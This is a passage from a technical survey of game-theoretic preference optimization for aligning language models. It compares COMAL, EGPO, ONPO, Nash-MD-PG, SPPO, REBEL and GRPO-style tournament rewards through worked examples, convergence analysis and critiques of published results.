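2. Make the solution the new reference policy.
3. Repeat.

Wang and colleagues call their version Magnetic Preference Optimization because the reference acts as a magnet that the trainer periodically moves. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as a "meta-algorithm" whose first step can use many existing training methods.

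Each outer round brings the policy closer to equilibrium, whatever the value of τ. Let $\mu$ be the current reference, $\pi$ the solution of its regularized game, and $\pi^*$ a Nash policy of the original game. The equilibrium equation says that $\log(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$ equals $P(y \succ \pi)/\tau$ minus a constant. Average this once under $\pi^*$ and once under $\pi$, and subtract. The constant cancels, which leaves

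$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \mu) - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[P(\pi^* \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\Big].$$

The bracket can't be negative, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy. The divergence from $\pi^*$ therefore falls by at least the distance the policy has moved. Progress stops only if the solution equals the reference. In that case every response has the same win rate against the reference, so the reference is already a Nash policy.

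The table shows the running example with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform starting policy.

| Outer round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL from the Nash policy | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.038 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 0.0094 | 51.3% |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.439 | 0.0027 | 51.3% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 0.0007 | 50.5% |

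A method with a fixed reference would stay at the round 1 result. The divergence shrinks to about a quarter of its previous value each round, although exploitability can stall for a round as this happens. With $\tau = 0.5$, the divergence would fall by only about 10% per round. A small τ requires fewer outer rounds but makes each regularized game slower to solve.

Both papers prove that the policy converges in the original game, but neither gives a rate for the outer loop. Liu and colleagues also assume that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response that the starting model can produce. They allow approximate solutions in step 1 and present this as an advance over Wang and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues mention a similar extension. The theorem in *COMAL* permits only an extremely small error, a divergence of about $10^{-23}$ from the exact solution in the first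 round of the running example. A geometric method can reach that precision with a table of three probabilities, but not with a network trained on sampled comparisons.

The language-model versions depart further from the proofs. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for an opponent that changes along with the policy, but to save memory they keep one frozen copy of the policy, which serves as both reference and opponent until the next replacement. If training between replacements ran to convergence, the policy would become the best reply to that frozen copy. This is a plain multiplicative-weights update with step size $1/\tau$, and repeating it makes the policy spiral away from the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. Stopping early makes each step smaller, which slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

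### COMAL's three-response experiment

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a game with three responses, small enough to solve exactly. The second response beats the first 90% of the time, the third beats the second 90% of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time. The only Nash policy gives the three responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, in that order. Every method started from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with enough samples per round to make sampling error negligible.

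Three of the methods never converged. Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) fits the policy to pairs of winning and losing responses under the Bradley-Terry model, then repeats with fresh samples. Each fit produced a policy that almost always gave one response, and the next batch of comparisons favored whatever beat it, so the policy kept jumping between responses. Iterative IPO (identity preference optimization) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and makes the multiplicative-weights update when it minimizes its loss exactly. Its policy circled the equilibrium and drifted away from it, as did that of the self-play method of Wu and colleagues.

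INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), a mirror-descent method for the regularized game, converged to the equilibrium of that game rather than the original. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the starting policy as reference, that equilibrium is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445). COMAL, which used INPO for its inner loop and updated the reference policy every 25 rounds, was the only method to approach the Nash policy of the original game. Its equilibrium gap fell by many orders of magnitude over 5,000 rounds.

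Each method behaves in the experiment as the theory predicts. The fixed reference leaves INPO's limit only slightly exploitable here, with the best opponent winning 52.9% of the time against it, while the methods that cycle are far more exploitable. A trainer who accepts 2.9 points of exploitability does not need the outer loop.

### Looking one step ahead

The second family approximates the proximal step instead of solving for it. The extragradient method, also known as Mirror Prox, first makes a plain update to get a trial policy. It then returns to where it started and updates again, using win rates against the trial policy:

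$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1/2}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big), \\
\pi_{t+1}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the running example, the policy (0.49, 0.17, 0.34) is close to the point where A's share peaked in the earlier run. Against this policy, A wins exactly half the time, B wins 40.6% and C wins 54.7%. With $\eta = 1$, the plain update gives (0.489, 0.155, 0.356). B is now rarer and C more common, so A wins only 49.1% of the time. The second line uses this lower win rate, and the policy ends at (0.486, 0.156, 0.358). This look-ahead lowers the divergence from the Nash policy from 0.0502 to 0.0491, whereas the plain update would have raised it to 0.0513.

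The formula for the outward drift shows why. For an update from $\pi_t$ that uses win rates against some policy $\pi'$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi') - \frac12\right)}.$$

If $\pi'$ is $\pi_t$, the logarithm is the same outward push as before. For small steps it is about $+\eta^2 V/2$, where $V$ is the variance of the responses' win rates against $\pi_t$. If $\pi'$ is the trial policy, the exponents average to a negative number because the trial policy beats $\pi_t$, and the logarithm is about $-\eta^2 V/2$ for small steps. The look-ahead therefore replaces the outward push with an inward pull of about the same size.

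Measuring win rates against the trial policy requires a second batch of samples in every round. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids this by extrapolating from the previous round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\,]\big).$$

The bracketed term is the current win rate plus its change since the last round. In the earlier run, A's win rate fell from 0.547 in round 5 to 0.501 in round 10 while its share was still growing. This update extrapolates that fall, so it stops the growth sooner. Near the equilibrium with $\eta = 1$, it shrinks the distance to it by about 1.4% per round, slightly more than the extragradient method.

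Exact proximal steps converge for any step size η, but both approximations fail when η is too large. Near the equilibrium of the running example, the extragradient method fails once η exceeds about 6, and the optimistic update fails above about 3.5.

### Four uses of the look-ahead

Zhou and colleagues apply the extragradient step to the regularized game, so each of the two updates starts from the geometric mixture of $\pi_t$ and μ that Nash-MD also uses. Their method, EGPO, converges geometrically to the regularized equilibrium. To bring the duality gap of the original game (twice the exploitability) below δ, they set τ proportional to δ and need about $1/\delta$ rounds. Plain mirror descent with the same τ needs about $1/\delta^2$, because its step size must shrink with τ. The trainer has to choose δ in advance, because for any fixed τ EGPO converges only to the regularized equilibrium.

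Tiapkin and colleagues also build on Mirror Prox and proximal steps. Their second penalty stabilizes training, but they still keep the original reference policy, so the method again converges to the regularized equilibrium.

In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues drop the penalty and apply the optimistic update to the original game. They prove that with their method, optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO), the duality gap of the average policy shrinks like $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for plain self-play. If the Nash policy is unique, the last policy converges geometrically.

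Their bound on the average, $4\sqrt{D}/T$, looks too small when there are many responses. Here $D$ is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy, which is $\ln n$ for a uniform start over $n$ responses. Suppose one response among $10^{470}$ beats all the others 60% of the time and the others tie. At their step size of one half, its probability relative to each other response grows by a factor of $e^{0.05}$ per round, so its probability stays close to zero for more than 20,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, an opponent who always gives that response still wins 60% of the time. The duality gap is then 0.2, while the bound is 0.013. The $1/T$ rate is standard for optimistic methods, but with a constant proportional to $D$ rather than $\sqrt{D}$.

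In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the last policy of the same update converges geometrically, without requiring a unique equilibrium. They assume that some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. During an initial burn-in phase, the policy may keep circling, and responses with tiny probabilities have to recover. The policy then approaches the equilibrium at a steady rate.

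In earlier work, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues (2020) bounded the burn-in by an expression containing $e^{4 \ln n/\varepsilon}$, where ε is the smallest probability in the Nash policy. For the three responses of the running example, this factor alone is about 390 million. Chen and colleagues replace the exponential with powers of $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

In simulations with 10 responses, Chen and colleagues' version converged geometrically, while the regularized methods leveled off at a gap that depended on τ. With 100 responses and a small neural network as the policy, it still did better than the others. ONPO is the same algorithm when updates are exact, but it failed to converge because of how it was implemented. It fits the network to a new target at each of its two steps, and Chen and colleagues allowed 10 gradient steps per fit. Their version, like EGPO, takes a single gradient step on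 a loss whose gradient matches the intended update. They lacked the computing resources to test it on a language model.

### Rates and conditions

The convergence proofs below, like the earlier ones, assume a separate probability for each response and exact win rates, except that EGPO's theorem allows for noise.

| Method | Game solved | Policy covered | Proven rate | Further conditions | Extra models or samples |
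|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Original | Last | Geometric within each outer round; eventual for the original game | Start gives every response some probability | One frozen copy as reference and opponent |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Same | Some Nash policy gives every response some probability | Frozen reference and previous policy when run with INPO |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last | Geometric; about $1/\delta$ rounds for a gap of δ in the original game | τ chosen in proportion to δ | Trial policy; two batches of comparisons per round |
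| ONPO | Original | Average | $1/T$ | None | Auxiliary policy; two fits to one batch per round |
| ONPO | Original | Last | Geometric | Unique Nash policy | Same |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen and colleagues | Original | Last | Geometric after burn-in | Some Nash policy gives every response some probability | Auxiliary policy; one batch per round |

Published comparisons of these methods disagree in places. Chen and colleagues give Magnetic Preference Optimization a rate of $1/\delta^2$, while Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence, which matches the method's own theorem for the original game. Both groups omit ONPO's result for the last policy.

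The full-support condition rarely holds for text, though Liu and colleagues call it mild. A response that loses to the Nash policy more than half the time can't have positive probability in any Nash policy, so a single string of gibberish among the possible responses breaks the condition. Near-duplicates also break it, because the Nash policy gives the slightly worse variant zero probability. Exact duplicates satisfy the condition but make the Nash policy non-unique, so ONPO's geometric guarantee doesn't apply.

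Even where the condition holds, ε can be no larger than one over the number of responses, and Chen and colleagues' burn-in bound contains $1/\varepsilon^6$, so the bound is not useful for $10^{470}$ responses. They don't believe it is tight, and the method may well work much faster, but the theorem can't establish that for text. COMAL's central argument is stronger, because the proof that each outer round moves the policy closer to $\pi^*$ requires only a Nash policy whose responses the starting model can produce.

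### Giving up the trusted model

A fixed reference keeps the policy close to a model that trainers trust. In the regularized game, the equilibrium can't change the relative odds of two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ (about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$) from their odds under μ. A moving reference removes this cap because each round penalizes only the latest change to the policy. If the preference model overrates an odd kind of answer, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward the original model.

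Zhang and colleagues reply that the penalty is unnecessary, because each optimistic update already stays close to the previous policy. But these small changes can accumulate. After $T$ rounds, the relative odds can have changed by a factor of roughly $e^{\eta T}$, which grows without limit as training continues.

Liu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with both theory and experiments. Their theoretical answer is that the divergences between successive references sum to at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_1)$, where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, so the policy can't wander indefinitely. This bound limits how much the policy changes on the way to the Nash policy, but the worry is that the Nash policy itself may reflect the preference model's errors.

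In their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trained policy lost at most about three points on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and coding, even after two changes of reference. They add that moving the reference at every iteration, as iterative IPO does, relaxes the constraint further but gives worse and less stable results.

During that run, Liu and colleagues also strengthened COMAL's penalty for departing from the reference fiftyfold after the first six iterations, from a τ of about 0.0007 to about 0.033, and cut the step size η from 500 to 10. With a weak penalty, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated quickly from the seventh iteration, although INPO kept its reference fixed. The stability of the Llama run may therefore owe as much to the stronger penalty as to the schedule for moving the reference. Their run with Qwen2.5-7B is cleaner evidence, since the penalty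 stayed constant and the policy kept its general abilities, but the methods with a weak penalty also remained stable there.

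## Policy gradients with a win rate in place of a reward

Training a language model requires replacing the exact win rates in these updates with comparisons of a few sampled responses. The most direct method keeps the policy gradient of standard RLHF and uses the result of a comparison in place of the reward.

### One step of Nash-MD-PG

Munos and colleagues call their policy-gradient version of Nash-MD Nash-MD-PG. One step works as follows:

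1. Draw a prompt $x$.
2. Sample a response $y$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and a response $y'$ from the opponent, a geometric mixture of $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy $\mu$.
3. Ask the preference model for $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$.
4. Move the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \Big[ P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

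A step along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely. The bracket scales this step, and a negative bracket reverses it. In the running example, with $\tau = 0.1$, a uniform reference and a policy of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the KL term for $y = A$ is $0.1 \log 1.8$, about 0.06. If the opponent answers B, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.34, and A becomes more likely. If the opponent answers C, the bracket is −0.26, and A becomes less likely. Over many samples, the steps average out to the gradient of the policy's regularized payoff against this opponent.

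The gradient step treats the opponent as fixed, even when the opponent is the policy itself. A policy's win rate against itself is always one half, so differentiating through both sides would give a gradient of zero.

The log ratio in the KL term is a sum over the tokens of the response. A token can't affect the terms of earlier tokens, so the trainer can drop those terms from that token's weight, which makes the step less noisy.

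If people can judge each pair immediately, the trainer can replace the preference probability with their verdict, recorded as 1 or 0. This avoids the errors of a learned preference model, but training has to wait for the verdicts. Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while a batch of pairs accumulates. In their theory, self-play over $T$ rounds keeps its no-regret guarantee if the batch size grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

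### Why subtract one half?

Because probabilities add up to one, the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a constant from the weight therefore leaves the expected step unchanged, but it can greatly reduce the noise. Ignoring the KL term, every weight lies between 0 and 1 without the subtraction. The update then pushes up even responses that usually lose, and they become less likely only because it pushes winners up more. For a uniform policy playing itself in the running example, subtracting one half cuts the average squared weight from 0.31 to 0.06.

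In standard RLHF, a good baseline to subtract from the reward is the policy's average reward on the prompt. This average is unknown and changes during training, so PPO trains a critic to estimate it. In self-play, the average payoff is exactly one half on every prompt, so a critic isn't needed to estimate it.

Subtracting one half from each verdict is a poorer choice against other opponents. If the policy wins 95% of the time against a fixed opponent and each verdict is 1 or 0, the average squared weight is 0.25 after subtracting 0.5, but about 0.05 after subtracting 0.95. The expected step is correct with either constant.

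### Sampling from the geometric mixture

Since the exact geometric mixture is infeasible to compute, Munos and colleagues mix the two models one token at a time. They run both models on the text so far, average their next-token log-probabilities with weight $1-\beta$ for the policy and $\beta$ for the reference, exponentiate the result and rescale it to sum to one, and sample the next token.

The error comes from rescaling at every token. Suppose both models begin a reply with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and both stop after "Yes". After "No", the policy adds "never" 90% of the time and "sorry" 10% of the time, while the reference does the reverse. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, the exact mixture answers "Yes" 62.5% of the time, because a geometric mixture gives less weight to responses on which the two models disagree. The token-by-token version answers "Yes" 50% of the time, because it picks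 the first word without accounting for the disagreement that follows "No". Such errors can build up over a long response. They vanish when $\beta$ is 0 or 1, since the opponent is then one of the two models.

The gradient is still a valid estimate of how to beat the opponent that produced the samples, but the convergence proof no longer applies because it requires the exact mixture.

### Other departures from the theory

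Nash-MD-PG updates the opponent after every gradient step, without completing the full Nash-MD update. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that holding the opponent fixed for several steps would be more faithful to Nash-MD.

They also tune $\beta$ separately from $\tau$. In the proof, $\beta$ equals $\eta\tau$ and shrinks toward zero, but in their experiments it stays constant for all 10,000 steps. So even if training converges, it reaches the regularized equilibrium only if $\beta = 0$, although other values may work better in practice.

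A plain policy gradient also gives rare responses much smaller updates than multiplicative weights does. If a policy stores one score per response and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a multiplicative-weights update raises each score by $\eta$ times the response's win rate. The expected policy-gradient step has an extra factor of $\pi(y)$, so the score of a good response that the policy gives once in a million samples barely rises. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the step to account for how the parameters affect the probabilities, removes this factor. Swamy and colleagues justify using PPO by arguing that it approximates the natural policy gradient.

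Nash-EMA-PG uses the same step with a different opponent, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}.$$

Munos and colleagues print the initial weights $\theta_0$ in the last term, but they call the formula recursive, and their values of $\beta$ make sense only if it is. With $\beta = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The idea of averaging comes from fictitious play, in which each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Averaging the weights only approximates averaging the policies. Nash-EMA-PG stores a third set of weights, while Nash-MD-PG runs two models for every token of the opponent's response.

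### Comparing a group of responses

Swamy and colleagues describe a version that needs no separate opponent. The trainer samples $K$ responses to a prompt from the current policy, compares them with one another, and gives each response the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$

Each response serves as an opponent for the others, and the expected value of its reward $r_i$ is its win rate against the current policy. Any method that trains on rewards can then use $r_i$, including PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

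Suppose the policy in the running example produces A, B, B and C. The last two columns show the advantages, the numbers that multiply the gradients.

| Response | against A | against B | against B | against C | Reward | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.267 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.467 | −0.044 | −0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | 0.467 | −0.044 | −0.27 |
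| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.367 | −0.178 | −1.09 |

Had the third response been C instead of B, A's reward would have been 0.5, and B would have had the highest reward, 0.567.

Comparing all pairs of $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or twice as many if the judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. That is 6 or 12 comparisons for four responses, 28 or 56 for eight, and 120 or 240 for sixteen. A reward model takes one call per response, with one response in the input instead of two.

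In their robot-control experiments, Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of samples they needed by comparing each new attempt with a queue of recent ones. In one set of tasks, this method used 1 million comparisons, while the reward-model baseline used 2.5 million. The queue doesn't carry over to language models, because the compared responses must answer the same prompt. Swamy and colleagues left experiments with language models to others.

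### A reward whose average never changes

With a fixed reward model, the average score rises as the policy improves, but the average win rate within a group stays at one half throughout training because the two rewards from each comparison add up to one. To measure progress, the trainer therefore has to test the policy against something fixed, such as the starting model.

Rewards also go out of date as the policy changes, so Swamy and colleagues kept less old data for reuse in training when their comparison queue was long.

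Win rates within a group always have the same average, which makes them an unusual case for GRPO. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as bonuses for diversity. They prove that subtracting the group mean trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in their group. This is the goal in a preference game, but it is a defect when the designer wants the group to do well as a whole, as with a diversity bonus. Their remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group's average reward. If the rewards were win rates, that credit would always be zero because the average is constant, and the model would learn nothing.

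Gao and colleagues also show that GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, amplifies within-group win rates by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, which changes the size of the expected step but not its direction. They also prove that the update is in general not the gradient of any objective and contains a rotation, which fits the circling of self-play in the running example.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change the game. In a group of two, the rewards are $p$ and $1-p$, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1 whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.99. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) makes a similar observation about ordinary rewards, that only their order matters in groups of two. In the running example, losing the margins would move the equilibrium to equal shares of A, B and C, as in Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries. The problem disappears if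 the judge returns a random verdict that favors the first response with probability $p$, because that response's advantage then averages $2p-1$. Larger groups preserve relative margins, but a group of nearly equal responses still has as much influence as one with clear winners.

### Pairwise judges in GRPO-type training

Much of the recent work that feeds pairwise verdicts into GRPO does so because scores from a language-model judge often fail to separate good responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it scored responses independently from 0 to 100, which left 66.5% of pairs tied. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, 3.9% were ties. The experiment tested choosing the better of two answers, so it doesn't show that direct comparison improves training.

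Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*ArenaRL*, 2026) tested this when training on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. They found that when all attempts in a group are good, their scores fall in a narrow range, and the judge's random variation is about as large as the differences between attempts. GRPO then amplifies this noise when it divides by the group's small standard deviation. ArenaRL instead has the judge compare pairs of attempts in both orders, ranks the group, and converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, before the usual GRPO normalization.

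To reduce the number of comparisons, they tried several tournament formats with groups of eight. The table counts each pair once. The last column gives the trained model's win rate against closed-source models' attempts at travel tasks.

| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
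| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded format first compares every attempt with an anchor, the model's attempt without random sampling, and uses the results to avoid pairing strong attempts in the first round. It does about as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. But the test set has only 250 tasks, so each figure has a sampling error of around three points and the order of the formats is uncertain.

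In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached 41.8% and GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%. Part of this difference may come from the judges' inputs rather than the comparisons, because ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer. *ArenaFlow* (2026) starts from the same tournament ranks and spreads the credit over the steps of an attempt.

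*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies repeated tournaments to long-form writing. It uses 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 required to compare all pairs, and it cut training time from 88.59 to 67.77 hours. Even with fewer comparisons, it scored 6.03 points higher than the all-pairs method. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses only one judge call per group. The judge reads all the answers that passed a correctness check and sorts them into tiers, which the trainer converts into win rates. If one answer is on top, two tie in the middle and one is last, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

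ArenaRL and *Tournament-GRPO* justify comparisons as a sharper training signal, an argument that doesn't require an equilibrium. Turning comparisons into a ranking also removes the cycles that motivate the preference game. Suppose a judge always prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, and the three enter a knockout tournament in which one of them skips the first round. Whichever response skips that round wins. Comparing all pairs would instead give each response one win and a reward of 0.5, so none would be favored over the others.

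Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for image generation, is closer to the game-theoretic approach. According to Zhang and colleagues, it compares all pairs of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. This is the group version of self-play, except that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and it is so whether or not the trainer is looking for an equilibrium.

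## Replacing the policy update with a regression or contrastive loss

A policy gradient step only moves the network toward the multiplicative-weights update, and almost every step needs fresh responses. Other methods use an ordinary supervised loss to train the network toward the policy that the full update would produce. The trainer samples a large batch of responses from the current policy, has them compared, and then takes many gradient steps on the results before sampling again. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) call this batched on-policy training in *Direct Nash Optimization*.

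### Taking logarithms of the update

With its normalizing constant written out, the multiplicative-weights update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

Dividing by $\pi_t(y)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

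In the running example with a uniform policy and $\eta = 1$, $\log Z_t$ is 0.501. The log ratio should therefore be 0.066 for A and −0.034 for B and C.

This equation is useful because a trainer can compute the left-hand side for any response with one pass through the new network and one through the old, and can estimate the win rate from a few comparisons. Only $\log Z_t$ is impractical to compute, because it contains a sum over all possible responses.

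The equation also holds for every response, regardless of its source. A policy gradient needs samples from the policy, but a trainer can fit this equation on text from another model, as long as the win rates are still measured against $\pi_t$. Rosset and colleagues use this to add GPT-4 responses to the training data.

Below, $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)\big)$ is the log ratio for the network in training, $\pi$, while $\pi_t$ stays frozen for the round.

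### A constant in place of the normalizer

Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$ in their method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\big(\rho(y) - \eta\,\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\big)^2\Big].$$

A response should gain probability if it wins more than half the time, lose probability if it wins less, and otherwise stay the same. To estimate the win rate $\hat P$, the method samples five responses per prompt and compares them with PairRM, a pairwise preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Each response's win rate is its average result against all five, including a tie with itself, so it can't exceed 0.9. The method trains only on the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores.

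The error in the constant is

$$\log Z_t - \frac{\eta}{2} = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\right)},$$

which is the outward push that makes self-play spiral away from the equilibrium. It lies between 0 and $\eta^2/8$. At $\eta = 1$ the constant is therefore off by at most 0.125, and in the running example by about 0.001.

But Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000 in their experiments. A win rate of 0.8 then gives a target of 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, so the response should become $e^{300}$ times as likely. This is usually impossible. For example, if a response has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, its log-probability is about −180 and can rise by at most 180.

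The constant is also unreliable at this size. Wu and colleagues derive $\eta/2$ by assuming that a coin flip settles the preference between any two responses, so that every response wins about half of its comparisons. They also work out the opposite extreme, a strict ranking in which the better response always wins. In that case $\log Z_t$ approaches $\log\big((e^\eta - 1)/\eta\big)$, or about 993 at $\eta = 1{,}000$, and the correct target for a win rate of 0.8 would be 800 − 993 = −193. The exact update would make a response with that win rate less likely, because it moves nearly all the probability to the top 1% of responses. Wu and colleagues choose $\eta/2$ because they are interested in intransitive preferences, and they suggest that the constant could be tuned instead.

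SPPO probably works despite these targets because training stops long before the network reaches them. For a single response, the gradient of the squared loss is

$$2\,\Big[\rho(y) - \eta\,\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

At the start of a round $\rho(y)$ is zero, so a descent step is proportional to $\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big)\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which is the policy gradient with a baseline of one half. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient because it samples once per round. If the target is 300, the step hardly changes until $\rho(y)$ has moved by tens of units. In that case $\eta$ mainly scales the gradient, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

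If training did reach the exact update at $\eta = 1{,}000$, the policy in the running example would almost always answer A after one round and C after two. SPPO's convergence theorem does not apply here, because it requires $\eta$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. With $\eta = 1{,}000$, the inequality in its proof guarantees only that the average policy's win rate against any opponent is at least 0.05% minus a KL term.

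### Shrinking the target for similar responses

A regression on win rates inherits any overconfidence in the preference model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives extreme win probabilities to pairs of responses that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then trains as hard on a change of wording as on a real improvement. Chen and colleagues pull the target win rate toward one half as the two responses become more alike:

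$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\,\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big).$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between a small separate text encoder's embeddings of the chosen winner and loser, with negative values set to zero. If $\hat P$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 0.9, the target win rate falls to 0.53 and the target for the log ratio falls from 300 to 30. Another loss term pushes the policy's own internal representations of the two responses apart.

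After three rounds with both changes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.8% for SPPO. The new target alone gave 46.2%, about half of the gain. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 1.4-point effect of the target alone could be chance. Chen and colleagues also report that SPPO fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard over three rounds, while their method rose from 30.0 to 31.5. They call SPPO's decline a "severe performance collapse", but 1.2 points is within sampling error on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts.

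Their theoretical argument is that the change keeps the game symmetric. Similarity doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so if each contest is scaled by its factor $1 - S$, the two preference probabilities still add up to one. But the scaled game can have a different equilibrium. Suppose A and C in the running example had a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs had a similarity of zero. C's margin over A would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02, and the equilibrium shares of A, B and C would move to about 0.42, 0.03 and 0.56. Under the original preferences, C beats this mixture 57.5% of the time. Discounting the judge's preference for C over A does no harm if that preference was noise, but it produces a worse policy if A and C differ by a single word that reverses the meaning.

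The training formula scales a response's average win rate rather than each pairwise comparison. At a Nash policy that mixes A, B and C, all the average win rates are one half, so the targets are zero for any value of $S$. Training with exact win rates therefore leaves the original Nash policy unchanged. The proof concerns an altered game, but in the training formula similarity changes the size of the steps.

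Chen and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose encoders can miss a negation sign in mathematics or a changed condition in code, but argue that a mistaken similarity weakens the training signal and never reverses it.

### Subtracting one response from another

The normalizer is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another:

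$$\rho(y) - \rho(y') = \eta\,\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big].$$

REBEL, a 2024 method by Zhaolin Gao and colleagues, fits this difference with a squared loss. For A and B in the running example, with a uniform policy and $\eta = 1$, the difference should be 0.567 − 0.467 = 0.1.

The subtraction causes a problem when data are scarce. Wu and colleagues point out that a loss on differences can be reduced just by widening the gap between the winner and the loser. Suppose the gap should be 2. Log ratios of 1 and −1 satisfy the loss, but so do −5 and −7, which make both responses less likely and shift probability to responses that nobody compared. This can't happen with enough data, because probabilities add up to one, but the loss doesn't prevent it when there is only one pair per prompt. SPPO avoids this problem by giving each response its own target, but it relies on a good value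 for the constant.

REBEL still needs a win rate for each response, which takes several comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove this requirement as well. Their method, INPO, applies to the regularized game, where the mirror-descent update is

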